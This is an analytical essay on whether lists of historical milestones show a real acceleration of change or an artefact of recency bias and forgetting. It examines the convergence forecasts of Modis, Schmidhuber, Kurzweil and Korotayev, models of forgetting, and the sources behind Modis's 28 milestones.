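# Recency Bias in Lists of Historical Milestones and the Appearance of Accelerating Change

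## Milestone lists and the charge of recency bias

A milestone list is a short chronology of what its author considers the major turning points in cosmic, biological or human history. Such lists often begin with the Big Bang or the first cells, continue through stone tools, agriculture, writing and the steam engine, and end with the internet. The gaps between entries shrink from billions of years to a few decades. Several authors treat the shrinking gaps as a measurement of how fast the world changes, and conclude that change has accelerated for billions of years. Some of them calculate a date, usually in this century, when the pattern has to break.

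Critics doubt that milestone lists accurately measure the pace of change. People know more about recent events, think of them sooner, and rate them before their consequences are clear. A list could therefore cluster towards the present even if turning points had arrived at a steady rate. This is recency bias, the tendency of a list to include too many recent events relative to their true share. Nobody has an independent count of the true share, so the charge is hard to prove or dismiss.

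### How a list yields a date

To make the argument, an author chooses events, dates them, measures the gap between each event and the next, and extends the pattern into the future.

Milestones are events that somebody has picked as major turning points, and no rule governs the choice. The forecaster Theodore Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, counts events as significant because "some investigator has singled them out as such among many others". Another investigator might choose differently. The dates can also be wrong. The sources that Modis collected put the Big Bang anywhere from 13 to 20 billion years ago, though errors of that size matter little when the gaps between milestones range from billions of years down to decades.

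A list of milestones gives their dates but not their sizes. To infer the amount of change from the dates, Modis makes the large assumption that all the milestones on a list are equally important, so that only their spacing carries information. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If importance is constant, the complexity added equals a constant divided by the gap, so halving the gap doubles the complexity added. He defends this equal-importance assumption by arguing that an author who keeps only the very largest events will end up with events of roughly comparable size.

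The premise makes the result sensitive to a single extra entry. If an author adds an event in the middle of a fifty-year gap, one milestone followed by fifty years without another becomes two milestones followed by twenty-five years each. Each of the two counts for twice as much added complexity as the original did, so the same half-century shows four times as much. Modis does rescale his sources to a common total, which corrects for a list that is longer throughout but not for one that is longer only at its recent end.

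The history of computing gives a short example of the last step, extrapolation. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber starts with the first mechanical calculators (around 1640), followed by Charles Babbage's design for a program-controlled computer (around 1840), the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled machines (around 1940), and the World Wide Web (around 1990). The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If the halving continued, the next gaps would be 25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on. These infinitely many gaps add up to exactly 50 years, so infinitely many further breakthroughs would have to fit between 1990 and 2040, and the gap between them would reach zero in 2040.

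That year is the convergence date: the date at which the shrinking gaps would reach zero if the pattern continued. Schmidhuber calls it the Omega point, a term he takes from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and he later extends the argument from computing to the whole of human history with the same result, about 2040. In general, if the last milestone fell in year t, the last gap was g years, and each gap is r times the one before it, the convergence date t* is

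t* = t + g × r / (1 − r)

The formula is sensitive to the choice of dates. Using particular years from Schmidhuber's account (1623, 1834, 1931 and 1990) instead of round numbers gives gaps of 211, 97 and 59 years. The first two gaps give a ratio of 0.46 and a convergence date of 2040, while the last two give 0.61 and a date of about 2080. A date within the author's lifetime is also unsurprising, because the last milestone on a list is nearly always recent and the last gap is nearly always short, so the formula tends to give a date soon after the time of writing. In *The New AI*, an earlier version of the computing argument, Schmidhuber himself described the extrapolation as a naive guess "driven by wishful thinking".

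People often call the pattern exponential, including Ray Kurzweil, the best-known author to argue this way. Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, objects that an exponential curve does not become infinite at any date. On a converging list, the gap from one event to the next shrinks by a constant factor, so the rate of events per year follows a hyperbola, C/(t* − t), which becomes infinite at t*. In the computing series C is 2, so in 1940, with a century left until 2040, the next gap is half a century. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to a list of Modis's that Kurzweil had also used, and got a constant of 2.054 and a convergence date of 2029. A constant so close to 2 means that the gaps on that list also roughly halve at each step.

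### What its authors conclude

Writers who agree about the pattern disagree about the future. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expects technological change to speed up immensely around 2045, while Modis expects it to slow. In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to his milestones. The exponential curve put the next milestone 13.4 years away, the one after it 6.3 years later and the third 3 years after that, with every future milestone arriving within 26 years. The logistic curve, which is S-shaped, climbs fastest at its midpoint and then levels off. It put the fastest change around 1990 and the next milestones near 2038, 2083 and 2152. Modis preferred the logistic curve because it fitted somewhat better and because he found the alternative absurd. About twenty years later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he noted that the exponential trend had implied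 milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared.

The physicist Alexander Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, proposed that what he calls biospheric revolutions follow a scaling law, with the gaps between them shrinking in a regular proportion. According to Korotayev, Panov calculated a convergence date of 2004 and soon afterwards began studying how scientific and technological growth slows down. Korotayev's refit of Panov's list gives 2027. Korotayev interprets such dates as turning points after which the pace of change declines, and sees no reason to expect the explosion that the equation implies.

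*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that one can read Modis's sequence either as the first half of a logistic curve or as the run-up to a singularity. The two curves nearly coincide over the past and separate only after the last data point, so the list alone gives little help in choosing between them. Both readings also depend on the list being right about the past. If it includes too many recent milestones, the case for Modis's peak of change around the year 2000 is weakened as much as the case for Kurzweil's singularity.

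### Where a bias could come from

Schmidhuber objected that the historians Kurzweil drew on for his turning points are all contemporaries and presumably share a bias. He then raised the same concern about his own list, asking whether such lists merely reflect how people allot memory to the past. He also sketched a forgetting rule, a formula for how many events of a given age are still remembered. But "memory" covers several processes, and correcting for one may not correct for another.

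Record loss is the disappearance over time of the documents, objects or fossils from which people could learn of an event. A household, for example, can usually find last month's receipts but almost none from twenty years ago, although it bought groceries just as often then. However careful the author of a milestone list is, they cannot include an event that has no surviving trace.

Salience is how readily an event comes to the mind of the person compiling the list. People in a river town who are asked to name its worst floods will probably start with the ones they lived through, even if the town library has newspaper reports of all the others. Salience can therefore bias a list even when the records are complete. Modis's first attempt was open to this bias because he and some colleagues drew up its twenty milestones in a brainstorming session. When critics complained that the choice was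 biased, he looked for lists by other people. Using those lists reduces the effect of his own habits of recall, but it doesn't remove the effect of habits he shares with the people who wrote them.

Early judgement means rating an event's importance before its long-run consequences are known. Newspapers print lists of the year's best novels in December, and someone who reads one of these lists forty years later may not recognise half the titles. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, concedes that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

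Modis's *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* treats AI as the latest of fourteen milestones and rates it as comparable in importance to the internet. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) keeps AI as the last milestone and dates it to 2023. By Modis's definition, the complexity that AI adds depends on the time until the next milestone, which has not yet occurred. He therefore fits his curve to the first thirteen events and extrapolates it to estimate AI's value. His choice of AI still affects the fit, because the thirteenth value depends on the 28 years between the internet, which he dates to 1995, and AI. If he had chosen an event from 2010 as the next milestone after the internet, that gap would be 15 years and the internet's contribution nearly twice as large.

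Contemporaries may also overlook events that later turn out to matter a great deal, which leaves a list with too few recent events. Early judgement therefore produces recency bias only where the overrated events outnumber the overlooked ones, and one has to check whether they do.

A fourth effect, which has little to do with forgetting or overrating, is that old events lying close together merge into one when historical resolution is coarse. Historical resolution is the smallest gap in time at which two events of a given age can still be told apart. If an author can separate two events only when they lie at least a tenth of their age apart, the shortest possible gap is a century for events a thousand years old and 100 million years for events a billion years old. Some merging is deliberate. Modis's combined list gives a single date, 430 million years ago, to the Cambrian explosion (a burst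 of new animal forms), the spread of plants onto land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, although one of his own sources spreads those events over some 240 million years.

That source is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and it shows how much resolution can determine the spacing of milestones. One second of the calendar represents nearly 500 years. Modis complains that Sagan seems to fill the calendar second by second instead of following the events, and the dates support him, since the entries for the last 4,800 years are 400 to 500 years apart and show no acceleration. If each second represented fewer years towards the present, filling the calendar the same way would produce shrinking gaps.

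### Telling the explanations apart

Two other explanations would mean the lists are largely accurate. Major events may really follow one another faster now than they used to. Or there may be more events simply because more people are alive to cause them, in which case the crowding of recent milestones is real even though individuals are no more inventive than before. The explanations are compatible, since a list could exaggerate a real acceleration. The useful question is therefore how much of the crowding each one accounts for.

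Lists from earlier centuries offer the most direct test, because recency bias would shift with the date of writing while the historical events stay fixed. If the crowding is real, an earlier list should look like a modern one with the end cut off and should point to the same convergence date. The computing series fits this pattern, since its last gap of 100 years still leads to 2040 when the series is cut off at 1940. If the crowding comes from bias, an old list should crowd towards its own time of writing, with events that later authors mostly leave out, and should point to a convergence date soon afterwards.

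Agreement among modern lists is weaker evidence. Korotayev admits he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov selected and dated their events, and says he took the lists seriously only after he had fitted both and obtained nearly the same equation. Modis and Panov worked independently and had no source in common, so it is unlikely that one author's whims produced the pattern. But both compiled their lists around 2000, so they could share the distortions that come with looking back from that date.

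Each suspected source of bias also leaves distinct evidence. Record loss should be worst for events whose traces perish easily, so estimates of how well documents, artefacts and fossils survive can show how many old events are missing. Surveys and counts of mentions in texts can measure salience if they cover events whose records nobody disputes. To test for early judgement, researchers can collect events that people declared historic in their own day and check how many of them later generations still rate highly. If most have dropped out, many of the newest entries on today's lists will probably drop out too.

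Merging recent events as coarsely as the old ones would test the effect of resolution by showing whether the gaps still shrink. The effect of population needs a different correction, since the events it explains did happen. Dividing their number by the number of people alive would show whether anything besides population has changed. Measures of change that don't rely on lists of milestones would avoid the problem of choosing events.

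## How forgetting alone could make history seem to converge

If people remember a smaller share of old events than of recent ones, and that share falls with age according to a certain rule, then events that occurred at a steady rate will seem to accelerate. The acceleration will also seem to reach its limit in the observer's own time, whenever the observer lives. Schmidhuber raised this possibility in 2006, at the end of the paper in which he argued that history was converging on 2040. His description is only a few lines long, but it is precise enough to yield predictions that one can compare with his list.

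### Eleven entries on a halving scale

Schmidhuber measures history in 80-year lifetimes, counting back from 2040. The oldest entry in his list is 512 (2^9) lifetimes back, the next is 256, and the distance keeps halving down to half a lifetime. Eighty years is longer than the average life in most periods, but he points out that many people reached that age throughout recorded history.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Years before 2040 | Approximate date | Main developments |
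|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40,960 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans start to colonise the world from Africa |
| 256 | 20,480 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 10,240 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 5,120 | 3100 BC | First high civilisations, writing |
| 32 | 2,560 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy; major Asian religions |
| 16 | 1,280 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
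| 8 | 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, voyages of exploration, European printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory of disease |
| 1 | 80 | 1960 | Post-war society, commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web, a mathematical theory of universal AI |

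Schmidhuber asks readers to allow each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent". Measured against the time remaining until 2040, that is about 4,100 years for the oldest entry, 64 years for the one at 1400 and 4 years for the one at 2000. Some of the events he lists are further than that from their entry's date. He puts the Reformation at about 1516, which is 116 years after 1400, or 18 percent of the 640 years between 1400 and 2040. He dates the web to 1990, which is 10 years before 2000, or 25 percent of the 40 years between 2000 and 2040.

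Schmidhuber describes his entries as the subjects of the major chapters in history books, and a single entry can cover many events. The one for 1400 includes an empire, gunpowder weapons, Chinese and European voyages, the Renaissance, printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution. *Celebrating 75 years of AI* reprints the list, adding the nuclear stalemate to the entry for 1960 and the end of the Cold War to the entry for 2000, but leaves every date unchanged. Schmidhuber seems to have started with the halving scale and then found developments to fit it.

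Developments that fit such a scale are fairly easy to find. On a timeline that gives every doubling of age the same length, a margin of 10 percent on either side of each entry covers about 29 percent of the line, so a development that falls at random on the line has about a 29 percent chance of fitting. If an author can choose among four developments in each doubling, the chance that at least one fits is about 75 percent, and with eight it is more than 90 percent. Any stretch of recorded history offers far more than eight, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the scale is real.

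Right below the list, Schmidhuber tells readers to take it with a grain of salt. He writes that he was born in 1963, is very interested in witnessing the Omega point, and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. This may lead him to find patterns that suit his wishes and ignore others. An author with no stake in the date wouldn't have this motive, but Schmidhuber next raises a worry about memory that applies to everyone.

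### The historian of 1525

To show how memory could mislead, Schmidhuber imagines a historian writing in 1525 who thinks of European printing (around 1444), the European arrival in America (1492) and the Reformation (1516). The second gap, 24 years, is half the first, 48 years. If the gaps kept halving, to 12, 6, 3 years and so on, the next breakthroughs would come in 1528, 1534 and 1537. These gaps add up to 24 years, so history would converge in 1540, fifteen years after the time of writing.

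This calculation is as sensitive to the chosen dates as the one for computing. If the historian dated printing to 1450 and the Reformation to 1517, the gaps would be 42 and 25 years, the ratio about 0.6, and the convergence date 1554.

On Schmidhuber's own list, printing, the voyages and the Reformation are grouped in one entry, at 1400. To the historian of 1525 they were three separate turning points, 81, 33 and 9 years old, and the pace of change would have seemed to quicken from one to the next. By 2006 the same events were 562, 514 and 490 years old, close enough in age to count as one episode, so a modern reader sees a single step in a much longer acceleration.

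Schmidhuber adds that his historian would have had in mind other recent events that people have since mostly forgotten. Because the historian is imaginary, the example shows how a false convergence could arise, but not whether anyone at the time saw one.

### Equal memory for every doubling of age

Schmidhuber then suggests a general rule of forgetting. Individuals, societies and history books may give the same amount of memory to each successive time interval going back into the past, even though the intervals get exponentially longer. Under this rule, the period from four to eight lifetimes ago gets roughly as much memory as the period from two to four lifetimes ago, although it is twice as long.

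One can derive the shape of the resulting list. Let m(a) be the number of remembered events per year at age a, where age means years before the observer's present. If the older of two neighbouring intervals is twice as long and holds the same number of events, its density must be half as great. So the density halves whenever the age doubles, and if the same holds for tripling and every other factor, the only density that works is

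m(a) = k / a

for some constant k. The number of remembered events between a younger age a and an older age b is then k × ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of the two ages. To move from one remembered event to the next, one must therefore divide the age by a fixed factor. If the rule leaves one event per doubling, the ages run A, A/2, A/4, A/8 and so on, where A is the age of the oldest.

The gaps between those events are A/2, A/4, A/8 and so on, which add up to A, the time from the oldest event to the observer. The convergence date is therefore the observer's present. This holds for any constant factor, even if the events themselves do not accelerate. If they occur at a steady rate, the rule keeps a smaller share of them as their age increases. A density of k/a is also a hyperbola, the same kind of curve that Korotayev fitted to the published lists, with the year of writing in place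 of his convergence date.

Suppose something important happens in a country exactly once every ten years. A chronicler in the year 2000 divides the past into periods of 50 to 100, 100 to 200, 200 to 400, 400 to 800 and 800 to 1,600 years ago, and has room for five events from each. The chronicler keeps all five events from the most recent period, half of the ten from the one before it, and only one in sixteen of the 80 from the oldest. The average gap between recorded events falls from 160 years in the oldest period to 80, 40, 20 and finally 10 years in the most recent, so the country seems to change sixteen times as fast as it once did.

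Suppose the chronicler has room for only one event per doubling and picks the oldest in each. The chronicle lists the years 400, 1200, 1600, 1800 and 1900. The gaps are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, so the dates converge on 2000. A predecessor who followed the same rule in 1500 would have listed 700, 1100, 1300 and 1400, and concluded that history would converge in 1500. Picking an event from the middle of each interval would change the years listed but not the convergence dates.

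In the example, a chronicler who keeps the most important events will choose the best five of 80 from the oldest period and take all five from the newest. The old entries will then tend to be much more important than the recent ones, contrary to Modis's assumption that milestones are equally important. Schmidhuber's list gives that impression in places, since it has entries for agriculture and writing and also one for the emergence of post-war society and pop culture. One would expect this if the rule were at work, but it is a hint at most because there is no agreed measure of importance.

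### Memory in proportion to 1/n

The paper ends with another forgetting rule, which Schmidhuber calls similarly plausible. Under this rule, all events older than about n years together get memory proportional to 1/n, whereas the equal-memory rule sets the amount for each interval.

He compares it to his Speed Prior, which assigns probabilities to data according to how much computation it takes to produce them. Under this prior, all the data that need more than about n computing steps have a total probability of 1/n. Replacing computing steps with years of age, and probability with memory, gives the 1/n rule. The analogy explains where the formula came from, but it gives no reason to think that human memory follows it.

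The two rules lead to different lists. If the number of remembered events older than a is K/a, the oldest event lies where that number reaches one, at age K. The next lies where it reaches two, at age K/2, and the one after that at K/3. So the ages run A, A/2, A/3, A/4, where the equal-memory rule gives A, A/2, A/4, A/8. (Schmidhuber states the 1/n rule only up to a constant factor, and this spacing is the case in which the proportion is exact.)

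For an observer in 2000 whose oldest event is 1,600 years old, the 1/n rule gives the years 400, 1200, 1467, 1600 and 1680. The gaps are 800, 267, 133 and 80 years. If the series continues, they too add up to 1,600 years, so the events again get closer together towards the observer's present. But the ratio of each gap to the one before it rises from 1/3 to 1/2 to 3/5 and approaches 1. A forecaster who assumed a constant ratio and used the last two gaps would get a convergence date of 1800, which is 200 years in the past, and would notice that something was wrong.

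The 1/n rule also crowds entries toward the present much more heavily than the equal-memory rule does. A list running from 40,000 years ago to 40 years ago needs a thousand entries under the 1/n rule but about eleven under the equal-memory rule, which is how many Schmidhuber's list has. If forgetting explains his list, the equal-memory rule is the better candidate.

### Why a constant half-life does not work

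Exponential decay, a common picture of forgetting, removes a fixed share of the remaining events in each period. It also thins out the past, but it produces neither pattern. The table applies all three rules to the country with one important event per decade. Under the exponential rule, the observer has forgotten half of all events after a century, three quarters after two centuries, and so on. The 1/n rule starts with the same five events as the equal-memory rule so that the two can be compared.

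| Age of events in years | Events that happened | Left by equal memory per doubling | Left by the 1/n rule | Left by a half-life of a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 100 to 200 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 200 to 400 | 20 | 5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 400 to 800 | 40 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 80 | 5 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |

With a half-life, the share of events that survive falls from almost all of those well within one half-life to almost none of those older than several. The oldest gaps in this example would be about 100, 58, 42 and 32 years. They shrink more and more slowly and level off at the true gap of ten years, so they don't produce a convergence date. In general, if the half-life is h, the gap after the j-th oldest event is h × log2((j + 1)/j). The sum of such gaps grows without limit as the series continues.

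No half-life makes exponential decay fit Schmidhuber's list, because exponential decay has one characteristic timescale and the list shows the same proportional thinning at 300 years as at 20,000. With a half-life of a century, an event 40,000 years old would have passed through 400 halvings, and no list could reach back to it. With a half-life of 10,000 years, a few such events would survive, but people would still remember 93 percent of events from a thousand years ago, and the last millennium would show hardly any crowding.

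A mixture of half-lives can, however. People may forget an election within years, a war within generations and the founding of a religion only over millennia. If the decay rates of different kinds of events are spread evenly between zero and some maximum R, the average share still remembered at age a is

(1 − e^(−Ra)) / (Ra)

This is close to 1 for very recent events and close to 1/(Ra) for old ones, which again gives the equal-memory rule. So the rule could still hold for history as a whole even if particular events fade exponentially. We have to use the measured forgetting curves to determine which shape is right.

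### How firmly the list points to 2040

Under the equal-memory rule, a list of milestones should converge on the year it was written. Schmidhuber's list, from a 2006 paper, converges on 2040. This seems to count against the forgetting explanation, unless the list fits convergence in 2006 about as well.

Moving the convergence date from 2040 to 2006 moves every entry back by 34 years. This shift is less than 0.1 percent of the distance for the entry 40,960 years before the end, about 5 percent for the one at 640 years, and about 11 percent for the one at 320 years, which is still roughly within his margin of error. The shift becomes too large to ignore only at 160, 80 and 40 years, where it is 21, 43 and 85 percent. Eight of the eleven entries are therefore nearly useless for telling the two dates apart. If one accepts the entries up to 1720 and allows an error of exactly 10 percent, any convergence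 date between 2008 and 2072 fits them.

The 2040 date rests on the entries at 1880, 1960 and 2000, which do favour it. Measured from 2006, the ages of the older entries roughly double at each step back, as the equal-memory rule requires, but the last three entries are 126, 46 and 6 years old, with ratios of 2.7 and 7.7. If forgetting had made the list converge on 2006, it should contain more entries from the late twentieth century.

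How much we can conclude from this depends on how closely the last entries fit the scale, and the one at 2000 fits only loosely. Its most famous item, the web, is dated to 1990. That is 50 years before 2040, where the scale has an entry at 40 years, and 16 years before 2006, where a scale ending in that year would have an entry at 20 years. Both differ by a factor of 1.25, so the web fits the two end dates equally well.

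An author in 2006 who wanted history to converge on that year could also have found events that fit. The scale would need developments near 1846, 1926, 1966, 1986, 1996 and 2001. The first long-distance telegraph line in the United States (1844), quantum mechanics (1925 and 1926), the Moon landing (1969), the Macintosh computer (1984), the cloning of Dolly the sheep (1996) and the draft human genome (2001) all match to within 10 percent, measured in years before 2006. Few people today would rank Dolly with the invention of writing, but the comparison might have seemed less odd in 2006. The entries that determine the date of convergence are also the ones people have had the least time to judge.

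A small change to the forgetting rule would even produce the date 2040. The density k/a can't hold up to the present, because it becomes infinite at age zero and nobody can remember more events than took place. Suppose instead that people remember the last few decades about equally well and remember gradually less from further back. A density of k/(a + s) has this shape, since it is nearly flat for ages well below s and close to k/a for ages well above s. By the same derivation as before, a + s, rather than a, now halves from each entry to the next, so the convergence date moves to s years after the time of writing.

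With s equal to 34, an author in 2006 would arrive at all eleven of Schmidhuber's dates and convergence in 2040, even if important events had always occurred at the same rate. With s equal to 15, the historian of 1525 would predict convergence in 1540. This would explain why such forecasts tend to fall slightly in the future, within the forecaster's lifetime. The match with Schmidhuber's dates isn't independent evidence for forgetting, because the value of 34 comes from the list it is supposed to explain. To test the forgetting explanation with the modified rule, one would first have to measure how memory declines over the first few decades and then check whether the measurements give the same s.

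### Sufficient is not the same as true

Schmidhuber poses all this as a question. He suggests that the way people allot memory may explain why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near, but he doesn't withdraw the list or the date.

Schmidhuber kept this doubt in later writing. The essay *Celebrating 75 years of AI* leaves out the historian of 1525 and the 1/n rule but keeps the disclosure and the equal-memory rule. In the update of the original paper, Schmidhuber (2012) ends the abstract by asking whether the apparent convergence is a by-product of how humans allocate memory. In a reply printed with the update, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello commend him for admitting that desire may drive those who see the Omega point approaching, but they are hostile to nearly everything else in it. They also accuse him of picking breakthroughs that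 suit his own kind of AI research. Their own example of a greater achievement was recent, since IBM's Watson had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the year before.

Modis went further in his chapter of the same 2012 volume, in a passage on memory that he recalls including over the editor's vehement objections. He argued that the farther back people look, the fewer important events stand out in collective memory, and that this "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He added that the appearance of an approaching singularity would then have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year. The derivation above makes his point slightly more exact, since the apparent singularity does have a date, but that date moves with the observer.

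By 2025 Modis had found two reasons to doubt that forgetting fully explains the apparent convergence. His forecasts depend heavily on the six most recent milestones, and people recognised the importance of most milestones instantly. Relying on recent milestones makes the forecasts less sensitive to what has been forgotten from the distant past, but more sensitive to which recent events he includes. If contemporaries saw at once that an event mattered, and later generations still agree, then early judgement probably didn't inflate its importance. But that doesn't rule out forgetting, because people in 1300 or 300 BC may have been just as quick to recognise the importance of many other events that are now forgotten and so missing from the list.

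Taken literally, though, the forgetting argument doesn't fit the oldest entries well. The three earliest items on Schmidhuber's list predate writing, and nobody preserved a memory of them. Archaeologists and other scholars inferred them from physical evidence, mostly in the last two centuries. A historian in 1525 would have known nothing about a migration out of Africa 40,000 years earlier. For these entries, the equal-memory rule would have to describe how much evidence survives in the ground, or how modern authors divide their space among periods they know only from research, rather than a memory that slowly fades. Either could follow the rule, but each would need separate evidence.

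Even where the rule fits, the list alone can't confirm it. The number of events per year that an author lists from a given period is the number that happened multiplied by the share that made it onto the list. In Schmidhuber's list, that number is roughly 1 divided by the distance to the convergence date. A constant rate of events would produce nearly the same pattern if the listed share fell as 1/age, and so would a complete list of events that really did speed up. The pattern could also come from a mix of the two, in which the true rate and the listed share each vary as 1 over the square root of the age, so that half of the apparent acceleration (on a logarithmic scale) is real and half comes from forgetting. Distinguishing these three cases requires a separate measurement of the true rate or the listed share.

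## What the published lists contain

Forgetting and real acceleration can produce lists with the same spacing, but how an author compiled a list may help distinguish them. Modis printed the data behind his 2002 paper, so we can see who chose the recent entries, who dated them, and how he reduced several hundred events to 28 milestones.

### Thirteen sets of events

To find data he could defend as unbiased, Modis searched the internet for chronologies of major events. He found scores of them, many written for classroom assignments, and kept those that stood out as complete and credible. With material from books and correspondence, he had thirteen sets.

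Three sets run from the Big Bang into human history: Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and a set from a book by the astronomer Jean Heidmann. Another is from the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer, and one from the physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk covers the history of the universe. Four sets cover the history of life, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a teaching website at the University of Arizona, a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the biochemist David Nelson. Three cover human origins, from the palaeoanthropologist Phillip Tobias, a book edited by Göran Burenhult, and a book by Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar. Modis compiled the thirteenth set himself.

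The table shows how many entries each set has in each age range, in years. An entry on the boundary between two columns counts in the older one.

| Set | 10 bn or more | 1–10 bn | 100 m–1 bn | 10–100 m | 1–10 m | 100,000–1 m | 10,000–100,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 100–1,000 | Under 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan | 2 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 47 |
| Museum | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
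| Heidmann | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Boyer | 1 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| Barrow and Silk | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Britannica | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Arizona | 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| UCLA | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Nelson | 0 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
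| Tobias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Burenhult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Johanson and Edgar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Modis | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| Total | 14 | 69 | 62 | 24 | 50 | 19 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 283 |

Modis gives the total as 302, but his appendix lists only 283 entries, not counting two of Boyer's that lie in the future.

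If events had happened at a steady rate and the sets were complete, each column would hold about ten times as many entries as the one to its right. Under the equal-memory rule, every column would hold the same number, as it would under a real acceleration of the same shape. The totals are much closer to equal. They fall from 69 in the column for 1–10 billion years to 10 in the column for 100–1,000 years, whereas at a steady rate they would fall by a factor of ten million.

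The totals also depend on which specialists' work Modis happened to collect. More than half of the 50 entries between one and ten million years ago come from Tobias and from Johanson and Edgar, who were writing about human ancestors. One of Burenhult's entries is a single fossil jaw, the Samburu maxilla. A book on dinosaurs would have added entries to a different column. Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Others, such as Sagan and the museum, wanted to put events into a time perspective.

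Only 15 entries are less than 1,000 years old, and two of those are the words "Present" and "Us" at the end of a timeline. Modis chose six of the other 13. Six more come from Sagan's, Boyer's and the museum's sets, for which he assigned the precise dates, although dating an event like Columbus's voyage requires little judgement. The last of the 13, Heidmann's entry for Copernicus and Galileo, is the only one that someone else both chose and dated.

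Modis says that the other authors neglected the twentieth century and that only Sagan's set addressed it at all, so Modis added milestones for it himself. A history of life can naturally stop at modern humans, but the museum's timeline jumps from the pyramids to Columbus and ends there, and Heidmann's ends with Copernicus and Galileo. So these authors did not crowd their lists with events from their own century. Modis added the cluster of events in the last hundred years, which matters most for the forecasts.

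### How the entries became 28 milestones

To combine the sets, Modis plotted all the dates on a histogram with bins that grow longer towards the past in a logarithmic progression. He chose the bins so that each contained one cluster of entries, and used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

Bins of this kind can produce a regular acceleration by themselves, just as a chronicle can if it has room for only one event per doubling of age. If each bin yields one milestone, the ages grow by a constant factor from each milestone to the next older one, even when the events happened at a steady rate.

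Modis says his choice of bins wasn't arbitrary, because the choice became obvious to him when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales with bins of different sizes. The bins can't have caused all the crowding, since some of the separate sets show it too. In the museum's set, for example, the gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years near the start to 1,700 years between writing and the pyramids. But the bins help explain why the combined milestones are so evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. In the version Korotayev reprints, each milestone between 10 billion and 50 years ago is on average 2.1 times as old as the next.

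The four newest canonical milestones are the industrial revolution, modern physics, a group that includes DNA and nuclear energy, and the internet. Their ages are 225, 100, 50 and 5 years, the same as in Modis's own set, so combining thirteen sets did not change the recent end of the list.

For most milestones, Modis estimated the error from the spread of dates around the peak. The peaks of the last 100 years have only one entry each, and so no spread, and he "arbitrarily" gave them the average error. In his fit, he therefore treated dates from one person as about as reliable as dates from several sources.

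Those dates also strongly affect which of his two forecasts fits better. The logistic curve had a total chi-squared misfit of 20.2, against 28.3 for the exponential. With the constants that Modis prints, the logistic curve at the Renaissance is still at about 91 percent of the exponential it initially follows. It falls to 66 percent at modern physics and 44 percent at the milestone for DNA and nuclear energy. So the data can distinguish the two curves mainly in the most recent gaps, and Modis chose the events on both sides of them.

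Modis supports the equal-importance assumption with Pareto's rule, under which 20 percent of milestones account for 80 percent of all complexity. But if importance follows a Pareto distribution, raising the threshold for inclusion doesn't reduce the relative spread in importance among the remaining events. With an 80/20 split, half of the events above any threshold are less than 1.8 times as important as an event at the threshold, while one in ten is more than seven times as important. In 2026, Modis defended the assumption by arguing that each milestone was transformative enough to reshape later development, but that criterion sets only a minimum level of importance.

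### The units of the Cosmic Calendar

Sagan's calendar is the largest of the thirteen sets, and its format distorts the spacing of its entries. It covers most of cosmic history by month, the period from the first worms onward by day, and the last day by clock time. Modis noticed that the calendar tends to have an entry for every unit, both in the monthly part and in the final seconds.

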